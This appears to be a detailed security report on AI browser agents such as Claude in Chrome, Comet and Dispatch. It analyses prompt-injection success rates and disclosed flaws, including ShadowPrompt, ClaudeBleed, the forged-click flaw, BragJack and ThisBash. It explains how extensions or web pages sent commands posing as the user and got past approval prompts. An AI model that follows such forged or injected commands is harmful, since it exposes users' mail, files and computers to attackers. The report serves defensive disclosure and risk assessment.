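Anthropic's safety page for the extension gives the figure of under 0.08% but few details about the test. The page's wording resembles the description of the November attacker, so the figure may come from a newer version of that test. If so, the fall from 1.4% to under 0.08% is a fairer measure of progress than the fall from 23.6%. Anthropic also warns on the page that new attacks may appear that the tests didn't cover.

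In the test with 129 web environments, Opus 4.8 with safeguards also had an attack success rate of 0.5%, at least six times as high. VentureBeat cites this figure from Anthropic's system card, the document that accompanies a new model. It applied when the model used extended reasoning before acting. With extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded. The Decoder reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios.

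With zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. This comes from a common rule of thumb that puts the upper bound at about 3/n when nothing happens in n independent trials, which here is 3/129. The upper bound would be lower for individual attempts, since each scenario can include several.

The results for Opus 4.5 are the clearest evidence that the rates aren't comparable. In November 2025, attacks against it succeeded 1.4% of the time with safeguards. In Anthropic's August 2026 test, they succeeded 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards from November 2025.

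The safeguards also did much less against the newer attacks, cutting the rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%, compared with a cut from 8.0% to 1.4% in the original test. Anthropic had also turned on extended reasoning and changed how it graded results, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the most likely explanation is that the newer attacks were better at getting past the safeguards.

Anthropic's current safeguards did far better on those same attacks. None succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5 when both the scan for injections and the check on actions were running. Anthropic says the few that succeeded against Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios. The next generation of attacks may well do better, given what happened to the previous safeguards. Anthropic retired its original test because the attack success rate against its newest models had reached 0%, even without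 the added safeguards.

These results are consistent with Zenity's. Zenity reported its Claude attacks in December 2025 and January 2026, when Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's newest model and the check on actions didn't yet exist. A skilled attacker could have succeeded then without unusual luck. Zenity Labs maintained in August that the risks persisted, but a demonstration against the current safeguards, with a count of failed attempts, would be stronger evidence than either side's general statements.

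Less comparable data is available for companies other than Anthropic. In the spring of 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks through connectors. The model scored 0.963 on a scale where higher is better, down from 0.998 for a predecessor. These scores don't measure the security of a browser extension. In December 2025, OpenAI said that some attacks on AI browsers would probably persist (Nolan, 2025).

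Lee and colleagues tested simpler attacks on two open-source products, BrowserOS and Nanobrowser, using 100 web tasks. Planted text got BrowserOS to open an address of the attacker's choice in 89% of cases and Nanobrowser in 52%. One likely reason for the gap is that BrowserOS's planning component read the page directly, while Nanobrowser's didn't. Attacks that required several actions in a row failed in these tests. Zenity later got commercial products to carry out such chains of actions, which suggests that the earlier failures reflected the effort put into the attacks more than any lasting limit.

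### What a rate of 0.08% means over many attempts

A rate of 0.08% is 8 successes in 10,000 attempts, so each attempt fails with probability 0.9992. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them all fail is 0.9992 to the power of 1,000, or about 45%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 55%. That chance is about 8% with 100 attempts and over 99.9% with 10,000. These are upper limits, since Anthropic gives 0.08% as an upper limit.

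The risk to one person from one attack is tiny, but an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people and may need only one of their agents to follow the instructions in it. If each attack succeeded 0.3% of the time, as with Fable 5 in the harder test, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Real attempts aren't independent, however, because the same text sent to the same model will tend to work repeatedly or fail repeatedly. In an extreme case, 8 in every 10,000 attack texts would always work and the rest never would, which still gives an average success rate of 0.08%. An attacker who picked one text at random and sent it to 1,000 people would then have a 0.08% chance of any success, instead of the 55% chance with independent attempts. But if the text worked, it would work on all 1,000 people, so the average number of victims is 0.8 in both cases.

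In Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. At that rate, eight independent attempts would produce at least one success about 79% of the time, but the test took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. Success evidently depended on the situation, with some situations easy to attack and others resisting almost every attempt. With safeguards, 200 attempts still produced a success 57.1% of the time.

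Anyone with a paid plan can install Claude in Chrome, so an attacker can try different texts on their own account until one works, then send only that one to other people. The average success rate over all texts therefore matters much less to the attacker than whether a working text exists and how long it keeps working. Anthropic can shorten that time because it adds successful attacks to a library it uses to train its models and safeguards.

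Real attacks may succeed more or less often than those in the test. A new technique may work much better than the known ones that Anthropic combined, while a crude attempt copied from an old blog post will probably do worse. The harm also depends on which accounts the extension can reach. A successful attack on someone who uses the extension only to compare train times may expose very little, whereas the same attack in Hanna's browser would reach a firm's mail and code. Most web pages contain no attack, so an extension that reads 1,000 pages faces far fewer than 1,000 attacks.

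## Commands from other extensions and from trusted pages

Anthropic's attack rates measure how often Claude follows instructions it finds in a web page or email. They don't cover attacks in which the extension itself passes the attacker's words to Claude as the user's request. Between March and September 2026, six security companies disclosed flaws that allowed such attacks, or similar ones, in Claude in Chrome, in the rival extensions Sider and MaxAI, and in several browsers with built-in AI.

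### Why a page's address doesn't identify the sender

Trusted pages are a vendor's own web pages from which its extension or built-in agent accepts commands. Claude in Chrome, for example, accepts some commands from claude.ai, the website where people chat with Claude. Anthropic built this so that the site could start a short demonstration for new users. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that assistants built into browsers work similarly. Gemini in Chrome accepts commands from gemini.google.com, and Comet's assistant accepts them from perplexity.ai.

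An extension's developer lists in the manifest which websites may send it messages. Chrome reports the origin of each message, and a page on another site can't fake this. But the origin identifies only the website, not who wrote the code that sent the message. On a claude.ai page, Chrome reports the same origin whether a message comes from Anthropic's code, a component from one of Anthropic's suppliers, or code that another extension has added to the page.

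Suppose Hanna installs an extension that sorts her Claude chats into folders. It has access only to claude.ai, so Chrome wouldn't let it read her Gmail. Chrome also bars extensions from commanding one another, as Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, explains. But the folder extension's code runs inside claude.ai. If its developer turned dishonest, that code could send Claude in Chrome the same message that Anthropic's page would send, and Claude in Chrome might then open Gmail for the extension. Claude in Chrome would then be a confused deputy, because it would be using Hanna's Gmail access on behalf of an extension that isn't allowed to read her mail.

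A prompt injection works only if the model treats text on a page as the user's instruction, but a command from a trusted page reaches the model as the user's own request. Training the model to ignore instructions in web pages therefore doesn't help. Manifold Security found two flaws in Claude in Chrome that worked the same way whether the side panel used Opus, Sonnet or Fable, according to a July article in The Hacker News (2026). The automatic check on Claude's actions might still stop a blatant attack, but it would have less evidence of one if it judges actions partly by what the user appears to have asked for, as the version in Claude Code does.

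These flaws are easier to fix than prompt injection. A developer can add a missing check to an extension in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to make a model completely immune to hostile text.

The terms for these attacks are unsettled. Forever Security calls its method "Prompt Forcing", which Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, contrasts with classic prompt injection. Manifold classifies one of its findings as "indirect prompt injection", a category in a list of AI risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. The category fits oddly, because the flaw does not involve the model misreading anything.

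The weakness is older than agentic extensions. SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data* describes an earlier LayerX method called "Man-in-the-Prompt", in which an ordinary extension accessed the chat pages of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek. An attacker could use it to extract data through the chatbot. When a chat page can also send commands to a browser agent, the same access can let an attacker reach every site the agent can use.

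### From any website to any extension on claude.ai

In December 2025, a malicious web page could take control of Claude in Chrome when a user visited it. Koi's *ShadowPrompt* describes how the page could silently send Claude instructions, which Claude treated as the user's. Koi, which sells software for monitoring extensions in companies, published its account when the extension had over 3 million users. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov told The Hacker News (2026) in March that the attack needed "No clicks, no permission prompts."

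The extension accepted commands from claude.ai and every address ending in ".claude.ai". One of those addresses hosted puzzles, supplied to Anthropic by Arkose Labs, that distinguish people from bots. An old version of a puzzle was still online and had a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in someone else's page. The extension would accept commands from that code because of the page's address.

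In Koi's demonstration, a malicious website obtained a lasting access token for the user's Gmail, Drive and contacts. This is worse than one-time access to the inbox because a token can work without the user's browser. Koi says an attacker could also have sent email as the user or exported chats with AI models, but doesn't mention GitHub. Koi also doesn't specify which approval mode the demonstration used, so it is unclear how the claim about permission prompts applies to people who had told Claude to ask first.

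Anthropic confirmed the flaw the day after Koi reported it on 26 December. On 15 January 2026 it released a fix that made the extension accept commands only from claude.ai itself, and three days later Koi found that the attack no longer worked. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because the page supplied by Arkose Labs still endangered people with older versions of the extension. Arkose Labs fixed the page on 19 February. Koi retested on 24 February and considered the matter resolved. It praised Anthropic's security team for its speed and told users to check that they had version 1.0.41 or later.

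The January fix dealt with hostile websites, but the extension still judged a command by the address of the page that sent it. In April, LayerX showed that another extension could exploit this by running a script on claude.ai. LayerX called the flaw ClaudeBleed. It tested version 1.0.69 and got Claude to do the following:

- share a file from Google Drive with an outsider
- send an email for the attacker
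- copy source code from a private GitHub repository
- summarise the last five emails in an inbox, send the summary to an outside address and delete the sent message

LayerX's claim that the attacking extension needed no permissions at all is a little misleading. The extension needed none of the named permissions, such as the one for tabs, but it still had to declare that its script runs on claude.ai. Chrome normally warns users that such an extension can read and change their data on that site, though this is a much milder warning than one about all websites.

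The attacking extension couldn't see into Claude's side panel, so the researchers had to infer what Claude was doing from the results, such as a sent email. They sometimes triggered a task repeatedly, and they give no success rate. LayerX also reported ways to get around Claude's confirmation requests and its refusal to share some company files.

Anthropic replied on 28 April, one day after the report. It called the finding a duplicate of an earlier report and said it had already prepared a fix that would remove the part of the extension that received these commands. Anthropic released version 1.0.70 on 6 May. According to LayerX, this version kept that part but made Claude ask for approval in the side panel, where another extension can't press the button.

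LayerX called this a partial fix. The new approval did nothing for people who had chosen "Act without asking", and LayerX said it had also found a way to bypass the approval for people who wanted Claude to ask. In its view, Anthropic hadn't fixed the underlying problem, which was that the extension couldn't identify whose code on claude.ai was sending the command.

LayerX had a commercial reason to sound alarmed, but Anthropic itself said later that spring, when it closed one of Manifold's reports, that the ClaudeBleed issue "remains open pending a complete fix". The partial fix still helped users in the asking mode, unless the attacker also knew the second route. By 21 May, when Manifold reported its findings in version 1.0.72, Anthropic had also stopped the extension from accepting free text from claude.ai. Other code on that page could only choose from nine preset tasks.

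### Sider and MaxAI

The next disclosure came on 10 June, when Weizman and Bashan (2026) reported flaws in Sider and MaxAI in *MaXSS & Spyder*, written for the security company Rebora. Many people use these extensions instead of Claude's. Weizman and Bashan counted 10 million installations of Sider and 1 million of MaxAI across the Chrome and Edge stores. An attacker again needed only a website and didn't have to get the victim to install anything else.

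Both extensions put a content script in every site the user visits, and a background process exchanges messages with all of those scripts. If that process doesn't carefully check what a message from one site may do on another, the first site can use it to act on the second. Weizman and Bashan classify the results as universal cross-site scripting, in which a bug in the browser or an extension lets an attacker run code in any site's pages. Ordinary cross-site scripting exploits a bug in one website and affects only that site's pages.

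Weizman and Bashan say an attacker could compromise the user's sessions on every website, run commands there and take over accounts. That would include Gmail, Drive and GitHub if the user is signed in, although their summary doesn't describe a demonstration on those three. They also mention a possible risk to files on the computer.

Lee and colleagues had found a related weakness in Sider, but their attacker first needed a bug in the browser and could then read other sites' pages but not click on them. Weizman and Bashan claim a worse result from an easier starting point. Both findings can be true, because code running inside a site's page isn't limited to the actions Sider's agent can perform. Such an attack may not involve the AI model. The agent's design still matters, because a side panel meant to help on every site needs access to every site, and a flaw in the panel has the same reach.

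Neither vendor answered the researchers. Weizman and Bashan told Google, which runs the Chrome Web Store, and then published the findings so that users could protect themselves. They advised people to remove both extensions, which were still vulnerable when the findings were published.

### A forged click and nine preset tasks

Manifold Security's findings show what Anthropic's changes in May achieved and what they missed. Of the nine preset tasks, three are practice tasks for new users and three work on DoorDash, Salesforce and the property site Zillow. The other three are more sensitive because they get Claude to read the user's Gmail, the latest Google Doc with its comments, and Google Calendar.

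A task is supposed to start when the user clicks a button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude's extension didn't check this record. Another extension running a script on claude.ai could therefore forge the click and start any of the nine tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) calls this a "fake remote control" problem, because Claude's extension can't reliably tell a user from a script posing as one.

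The forged click lets an attacker do much less than ClaudeBleed did. The attacker can choose a task but can't write one, so there is no obvious way to have Claude email a document to a stranger. The Hacker News describes how a script could start the Gmail task, but not how the attacker would collect what Claude had read. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 for users whom Claude asks first, because they would have to approve the task before Claude read anything, and 9.6 for users of "Act without asking", where the task runs straight away. Anthropic has made automatic approval the default, so fewer people now have the protection on which the lower rating was based.

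Manifold's other finding was about how the side panel decides, as it opens, whether Claude must ask for approval. In the versions Manifold tested, nothing outside the extension could influence that decision. If a future bug allowed outside influence, an attacker could combine that bug with the forged click to avoid the approval step.

Manifold reported both findings on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both reports. It gave a different reason for each:

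| Finding | Anthropic's reason for closing the report | Manifold's position |
|---|---|---|
| Forged click | The ClaudeBleed report already covered the underlying problem | The code was still the same in version 1.0.80 |
| Approval mode at start-up | Only the extension itself can set this mode, for tasks the user has told it to run unattended | The panel should always open in the mode that asks |

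Closing the forged-click report as a duplicate was reasonable, because both problems come from trusting whatever runs on claude.ai. The original report's status had changed to "resolved" before 9 June, but Manifold examined version 1.0.80 on 7 July and found the relevant code identical to version 1.0.72. The Hacker News unpacked that version itself, went through all 90 JavaScript bundles and confirmed both findings. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* also reported that the code had stayed the same through eight updates. "Resolved" could have meant that a fix was coming or that Anthropic had decided to accept the remaining risk. Anthropic hadn't commented publicly by 14 July.

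Manifold and Anthropic largely agree on the facts of the start-up finding, but disagree about whether a vendor should fix a weakness that does no harm until someone finds another. Anthropic's answer is common, because security teams have long lists of bugs that attackers can already use. But LayerX had reported an outside route to a session without approvals in version 1.0.70 only weeks earlier, so the scenario Manifold raised was plausible.

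### The Gemini flaw and BragJack

The September disclosure grew out of a flaw in Chrome itself. Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on 23 October 2025, and it was later listed as CVE-2026-0628 in the public catalogue of security flaws. Google fixed it in early January 2026, in Chrome version 143.0.7499.192, and Gal Weizman described it publicly in March.

The flaw illustrates why an address is weak evidence. Chrome lets extensions alter websites in ordinary tabs, including Gemini's, and an attacker gains no special powers by doing so. But when the Gemini page loads in Chrome's Gemini panel, the browser gives it abilities that websites don't have, including taking screenshots and reading local files. Google hadn't prevented extensions from altering the page there too, so an extension's code in the panel would have had those abilities even though Chrome had never granted them to the extension.

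The attack needed permission to change web pages and permission to change the browser's network traffic. Many legitimate extensions have both permissions, and ad blockers commonly use them.

By September, Weizman was at Forever Security and had applied the same idea to four more products: Comet, Microsoft Edge, the AI browser Opera Neon, and Claude in Chrome. The company named the whole set BragJack. It describes each product as having a "body" in the browser, which can see and act, and a "brain" on the vendor's servers, which sends the body commands. The body accepts commands from one trusted page, so an extension that gets its code into that page can send commands in the brain's place.

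| Product | Could the extension control the agent? | Fix | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | No, but it gained access to files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone | Early January 2026 | $7,000 |
| Comet | Yes | None confirmed | $7,000 |
| Edge | Yes | 2 July 2026, in version 150.0.4078.48 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | None confirmed | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | None confirmed | $600 |

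Trent reports that in one demonstration an agent was made to summarise a user's emails and send them out. He says Google and Microsoft issued patches, but mentions only bounties for the other vendors. Bounties (payments to researchers who report flaws) are a poor guide to severity because each company sets its own rates. The Chrome flaw has an official severity score of 8.8 out of 10, given by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, while the Edge flaw has an official score of 4.2.

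The coverage is inconsistent about how much the victim has to do. The Hacker News mentions a single click, but reproduces a table from Forever Security in which none of the five attacks needs a click. The Gemini case may explain the difference. According to Unit 42, the user only had to click the button that opens the assistant, and the attack then needed no further action from them.

The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no CVE identifier and rest on Forever Security's own account. Weizman worked on the Gemini flaw, the Sider and MaxAI flaws, and BragJack, so these findings are also less independent of the earlier disclosures than the company names suggest. All five vendors paid for the reports, which indicates that each found something in them worth rewarding. The claim about Claude is also plausible because LayerX and Manifold had reached Claude through claude.ai with their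 own methods.

### What is fixed as of December 2026

There are confirmed fixes for the flaws that let any website command Claude and for those that let an extension hijack the Gemini panel or Edge's Copilot. For the other flaws, the public evidence is older or incomplete.

| Flaw | Foothold | What the software didn't check | What the attacker could reach | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
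| ShadowPrompt (Claude) | Any website the user visited | Whether the command came from claude.ai itself | A token for Gmail, Drive and contacts | Fixed on 15 January 2026; supplier's page fixed on 19 February |
| ClaudeBleed (Claude) | An extension with a script on claude.ai | Whose code on claude.ai sent the command | Gmail, Drive and a private GitHub repository | Narrowed in May; complete fix not confirmed |
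| Sider and MaxAI | Any website the user visited | Presumably what one site's messages could do on another | Signed-in sessions on any site | Not fixed when disclosed on 10 June |
| Forged click (Claude) | An extension with a script on claude.ai | Whether a person had clicked | Preset tasks that read Gmail, a Google Doc and Calendar | Present in version 1.0.80 in July; later versions not confirmed |
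| Start-up mode (Claude) | Another flaw inside the extension | Whether the user had just agreed to skip approvals | Nothing by itself | Present in version 1.0.80 in July; later versions not confirmed |
| CVE-2026-0628 (Gemini in Chrome) | An extension with two common permissions | Whether an extension had altered the page in the panel | Local files, screenshots, camera and microphone | Fixed in early January 2026 |
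| BragJack (Edge) | An extension with two common permissions | Whose code was running in the trusted page | Control of the agent | Fixed on 2 July 2026 |
| BragJack (Comet, Opera Neon, Claude) | An extension with two common permissions | Whose code was running in the trusted page | Control of the agent | Disclosed in September; no fix confirmed |

Anthropic has released many versions of its extension since July and replaced the side panel with Cowork, and it may have removed the code that Manifold examined. Later disclosures give some reason to doubt this. BragJack, disclosed in September, included Claude in Chrome. In November, Weizman argued in *ThisBash Escape* that Anthropic was retiring one feature that let claude.ai command an agent on the user's computer but keeping the same design in others, including Cowork.

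Two rounds of patches to Claude in Chrome in 2026 restricted what attackers could do. After January, an attacker could no longer use ShadowPrompt from a web page and had to get another extension into the victim's browser, which is considerably harder. After May, that extension could no longer send Claude its own prompts through the route LayerX had used. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that the patches brought "no reduction in exposure" because they don't change what the agent is authorized to do while it works. Borah is right that Claude can still use every signed-in account, so the next flaw of this kind would expose the same things as the last.

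### The objection that the browser is already compromised

Most of these attacks need a malicious extension, which can harm the person who installed it with or without Claude. Unit 42 acknowledges that researchers have often found attacks of this kind uninteresting for that reason. Control of Claude may add little to what the attacker can already do.

Extensions can do a great deal of harm by themselves. Another Unit 42 article explains that they can read and change web pages, intercept network requests, use cookies, and quietly watch what appears in Gmail. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Chrome Browser Extensions* (2024) warned that extensions compromised in real attacks could steal signed-in sessions and let attackers impersonate users without a password. Several of the extensions it listed, such as "Bard AI chat" and "ChatGPT Assistant", were AI helpers.

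7AI's *CRXfiltrate* (2026) describes a family of 48 malicious extensions for Chrome, Edge and Firefox. They remove two protections from every site the user visits and then run code from the attacker's server in signed-in tabs, all without needing an AI agent.

So the objection has force, but how much depends on what the attacker had to begin with.

It doesn't affect ShadowPrompt or the Sider and MaxAI flaws. In those cases the attacker started from a website, which the same-origin policy would have stopped from reading Gmail. All the attacker's access to the victim's accounts came through the AI extension.

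The objection is strongest for the many extensions with access to all sites. Such an extension can already read an open Gmail page and act in it, so an attacker who controls one gains few new accounts by hijacking Claude. The agent would mainly save the attacker from writing separate code for Gmail, Drive and GitHub and repairing it whenever a site changed its layout, since Claude can navigate all three from a sentence in plain English. The agent's actions may also be harder to spot, because a website can recognise a click generated by a script but not one of Claude's.

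Hanna's folder extension works only on claude.ai. Without the agent, it could read and change her Claude chats. Because she has connected Gmail, Drive and two GitHub repositories to Claude, it might also reach some of that data by typing into the chat, as in LayerX's older "Man-in-the-Prompt" method. It couldn't open the supplier's portal or any other repository itself, but ClaudeBleed would have let it command an agent that could.

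For a user without connectors, the extension would have gained even more, going from access to one chat site to access to every account open in the browser. Chrome's warning would have mentioned only the chat site, so even a careful person would have had no reason to expect this. LayerX thinks such an extension would probably pass the store's review because it would request so few permissions. Few existing extensions are likely to have access to claude.ai but not to Gmail, but an attacker could publish one for this purpose or buy one that people already use.

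The same extension gains less from Manifold's forged click. It could make Claude read mail that the extension couldn't open itself, but only through a preset task, and in some modes only if the user approved.

BragJack is harder to judge because the access it adds depends on which sites the extension's two permissions cover. An ad blocker usually has them for every site, so an attacker who controlled one could already read mail in Gmail without Edge's or Claude's agent. If the permissions covered only the vendor's trusted page, the agent would supply nearly all of the access. The Gemini flaw counts against the objection in both cases because the hijacked panel could turn on the camera without the user's consent and read files across the computer, neither of which an extension can do even with access to every website.

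## From the browser to the rest of the computer

Chrome runs web pages and extensions in a sandbox, which keeps their code away from the computer's files and other programs. An extension can act outside the sandbox only with the help of a program that already runs outside it. Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's extension can work with their vendors' desktop apps, which contain agents that can run commands. Claude's desktop app also took instructions through the user's online account. In 2026, a security company used that route to run code on a computer from an extension on claude.ai.

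### How an extension talks to a desktop program

Native messaging lets a browser extension exchange messages with a program on the same computer. The extension needs a permission for this, which triggers the installation warning about "cooperating native applications". According to Google's *Native messaging*, the program's developer must also register it with the browser by saving a small file on the computer, listing the program's location and every extension that may contact it.

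When one of those extensions requests the program, Chrome starts the program as a separate process and identifies the calling extension to it. Content scripts can't message the program directly and have to go through the extension's background process. A hostile web page would therefore need to exploit a flaw in the extension, or get a model to follow instructions in the page's text, to send the program a message.

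Chrome warns users that an extension can communicate with programs on their computer, but it doesn't ask them to approve the file that registers a program for this. Edge uses the same system, and Microsoft's *Native messaging* explains that the browser reads and validates the file but doesn't install or manage it.

The program runs outside the sandbox with the user's own permissions. This matters less if the program has a narrow job. For instance, a password manager's app might accept only requests for a saved login, so an extension couldn't use it to read a tax return. An agent's job is much broader. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) describes Claude opening files, running developer tools, and pointing and clicking in other programs when it has no better way to do a task.

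### What the vendors use the link for

In most uses that Anthropic documents, the desktop agent directs the browser. Claude Code can build a web page, have the extension open it in Chrome, and read the errors that appear. Claude's desktop app can also use the extension for the parts of a task that need a browser. This is off by default in the app, and users have to enable it for each conversation.

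The desktop agent also receives the contents of web pages. If Claude Code is debugging a site that displays comments from strangers, it may read an attacker's comment while it has the ability to edit code and run commands. The approvals and classifiers still apply, but a successful prompt injection could do more damage through Claude Code than through an agent that can only click.

A Cowork session started from the side panel in Chrome runs on Anthropic's servers, but it can work with files on the user's computer while Claude Desktop is open and connected.

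OpenAI's extension has the same native messaging permission, and people usually start its tasks in the desktop app, so it presumably works in a similar way. Codex's sandbox should limit what a hijacked task could do to the computer, as long as the approval requirement for actions outside the sandbox works.

### The complaint about Claude Desktop

In April 2026 Alexander Hanff, who writes the blog That Privacy Guy, found a registration file from Anthropic in his Brave browser's folder. He had installed Claude Desktop on that Mac but had never installed a Claude extension. On a second Mac he found seven identical files, for Chrome, Brave, Edge, Arc, Vivaldi, Opera and Chromium, although the machine had only Chrome and Brave. (Hanff counts four missing browsers, but his own list shows five.)

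Claude Desktop had created the file for Chrome on 20 December 2025 and the other six on 19 January 2026. Its logs recorded 31 rounds of registration. According to Hanff, the app rewrites the files every time it starts, so deleting them works only until the next launch. Claude Code's browser link worked with Chrome and Edge but not yet with Brave or Arc, according to Anthropic's documentation at the time.

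Each file allowed three extensions to start a helper program inside Claude Desktop, but didn't install any of them. The helper did nothing until one of the extensions called it. Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs spyware on macOS* (2026) reports that Hanff described this as a "backdoor", and he calls it a "spyware bridge" in his own headline. "Spyware" is an overstatement, because Hanff reports no data collection and describes the helper as dormant.

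His objection about consent is stronger. Anthropic's current instructions tell people to turn on the connector in Claude Desktop and then install the extension, which suggests that users choose to create the link. On Hanff's machines, the registration came first, and he saw no prompt asking about it. If he later installed Edge and added one of the three extensions, Claude Desktop's half of the link would already be in place.

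The security risk is harder to judge. Hanff argues that an attacker who took over one of the three extensions could immediately run code outside the sandbox, but he presents this as a threat scenario rather than a tested attack. The attacker could certainly start Anthropic's helper and send it messages, but the result would depend on which requests the helper accepts. Hanff also warns that one registration serves every profile in a browser. But an extension can call the helper only from a profile where it is installed, so the registration alone doesn't connect someone's work and home profiles.

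In Hanff's professional opinion, the files breach the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which generally requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device. He wanted Claude Desktop to ask first and to register only in the browser where the user had chosen to install the extension. Both seem feasible, since a program can save its registration file at any time. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the complaint publicly.

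### ThisBash

Anthropic's Dispatch let people send work to their computer from a phone. While Claude Desktop is open, the computer registers as a Dispatch host, according to Anthropic's *Run tasks in the background with Dispatch*. An agent divides each request into tasks and runs them in Cowork or Claude Code. If a task needs permission, Claude forwards the question to the user and treats ten minutes without a reply as a refusal.

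Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* warns that an instruction from a phone can lead to local files being read, moved or deleted, and that some of the results may be impossible to undo.

On 4 November 2026, Weizman disclosed a flaw in Dispatch that his company, Forever Security, calls ThisBash. Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, even though the site didn't link to the feature (The Hacker News, *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code*, 2026). An extension that could run scripts on claude.ai could therefore give Claude Desktop a task, and Claude would treat it as coming from the user.

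In Forever Security's test, Claude installed a software package that opened the Calculator app, a harmless way to show that an attacker could run code. The extension got past Claude's initial caution and its approval prompts because it controlled the page that displayed Claude's questions. The researchers say the same method could have stolen files or installed a backdoor.

The attack didn't use native messaging, so Chrome's controls on that link were irrelevant. The victim didn't need to have Claude in Chrome either.

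| | Native messaging | Dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Between the browser and a program on the same computer | From a phone or claude.ai to Claude Desktop, through the user's Claude account |
| Who can send messages | Extensions named in the program's registration file | Whoever controls the user's signed-in session |
| What an extension needs | The native messaging permission | The ability to run scripts on claude.ai |
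| What must be running | The browser, which starts the program when needed | Claude Desktop, on a computer that is awake |

Forever Security ran its test with the browser and Claude Desktop on the same computer. It says the extension could also have reached a different computer signed in to the same account, but it didn't demonstrate this. The claim is plausible, since Dispatch lets one device give work to another. The researchers reported no real attacks.

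Weizman argues that a signed-in web session doesn't prove that the user authorised a command on their computer. Many websites accept a session as proof for ordinary actions, but some, such as GitHub, ask for a new login before the most sensitive ones. Confirming authorisation was awkward for Dispatch, because requiring a button press on the desktop's own screen would block an extension in another computer's browser but also a user on a train with only a phone.

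### A retirement that came late

Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May 2026. Anthropic accepted the report as valid on 19 May but closed it as a duplicate of a problem the company had already found internally, according to the researchers' account in The Hacker News. On 13 October, Anthropic told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming to do so by the end of the month.

Anthropic missed that target. In early November it still said on its help page that existing users could keep using Dispatch "for now", although new users could no longer get it. Anthropic told users by email on 30 November that it would close the service in stages from 7 December (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Anthropic tue Claude Dispatch, son agent piloté depuis le smartphone*).

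According to *Claude Dispatch migrieren* (Januschewsky, 2026), each account has its own closing date, and Dispatch works as usual until then. Users get seven days' notice inside Dispatch. Weizman said on 4 November that the flaw was still exploitable, and there has been no sign of a separate fix since. If Anthropic hasn't made one, even the first accounts to close will have been exposed for nearly seven months after the report.

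The attack may still be possible after the retirement. Weizman claims that extensions can carry it out through Cowork sessions and through Claude Code Remote Control, which lets people direct a programming session on their computer from elsewhere. His write-up doesn't include a test of either route, and Forever Security has promised a follow-up.

Other accounts support part of the claim. GadgetBond's *Claude Code now starts from your phone* (2026) confirms that people can start Remote Control sessions on a phone and that the work runs on their own machine. Anthropic's description of the side panel shows that a Cowork session can use local files through Claude Desktop. Neither shows that an extension could give the commands and get past the approvals, which it would have to do for these features to be as dangerous as Dispatch. Whether one could is a pressing question because Januschewsky recommends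 Remote Control to Dispatch users who write code.

Cowork tasks that run only on Anthropic's servers pose less risk to the user's computer. An attacker who hijacked one might still reach the user's connectors but couldn't run commands on a laptop that was switched off.

The only statement attributed to Anthropic about these wider concerns is in Jornal 24 Horas' *Falha em recurso do Claude permitia execução remota de códigos* (2026), a Brazilian repost of a TecMundo article. It reports that Anthropic stressed that its automation features go through constant security reviews, but it gives no source and doesn't address whether Remote Control or Cowork has the flaw.

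### One account on two computers

Suppose a programmer uses a paid Claude subscription on a home computer and a work laptop, with Dispatch turned on. The employer controls which extensions people can install on the laptop and keeps its code off home computers. It does not control the browser at home, where the programmer once installed a coupon finder that can run on every site.

If the coupon finder turns malicious, it could use claude.ai on the programmer's private computer to send a task to Claude Desktop on the managed laptop, because Dispatch treats the two computers as devices on the same account. Claude would carry out the task with the programmer's permissions on the laptop, so it might read the employer's source code or use cloud credentials stored there. The employer's extension rules wouldn't prevent this, because the coupon finder isn't on the laptop. Separate Chrome profiles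 wouldn't prevent it either, because the task doesn't pass through Chrome on the laptop.

The link could presumably work in the other direction too. A malicious extension in the laptop's browser might reach family documents on the home computer if Claude Desktop was open there.

According to The Hacker News, Forever Security has found customers' work computers on which someone had set up Dispatch across devices with a personal Claude account. Forever Security gave no numbers, and it sells protection for such computers. But its observation fits how Anthropic offered Dispatch, which required a Pro, Max or Ultra plan and wasn't available through Team or Enterprise plans. An employee who wanted it at work therefore needed a subscription that their employer's Claude administrator probably didn't manage.

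An attacker might not have to send a new task to obtain work data. Anthropic says Dispatch keeps everything in one continuous conversation, where Claude delivers finished results such as spreadsheets and memos. If the programmer had asked for a summary of a confidential file at work, an extension that could open that conversation at home could presumably read the summary.

Moving away from Dispatch can also carry work data into a personal account. Users on Pro, Max and Ultra plans can copy their Dispatch memory, chat history and list of scheduled tasks into a Claude project. Januschewsky points out that this uploads data that had previously stayed on the computer, and advises anyone in doubt whose chats contain client or staff data to save a local copy instead. A programmer who copied the data into a project on a work laptop could open it at home.

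## What a hijacker gains, and what attackers have done so far

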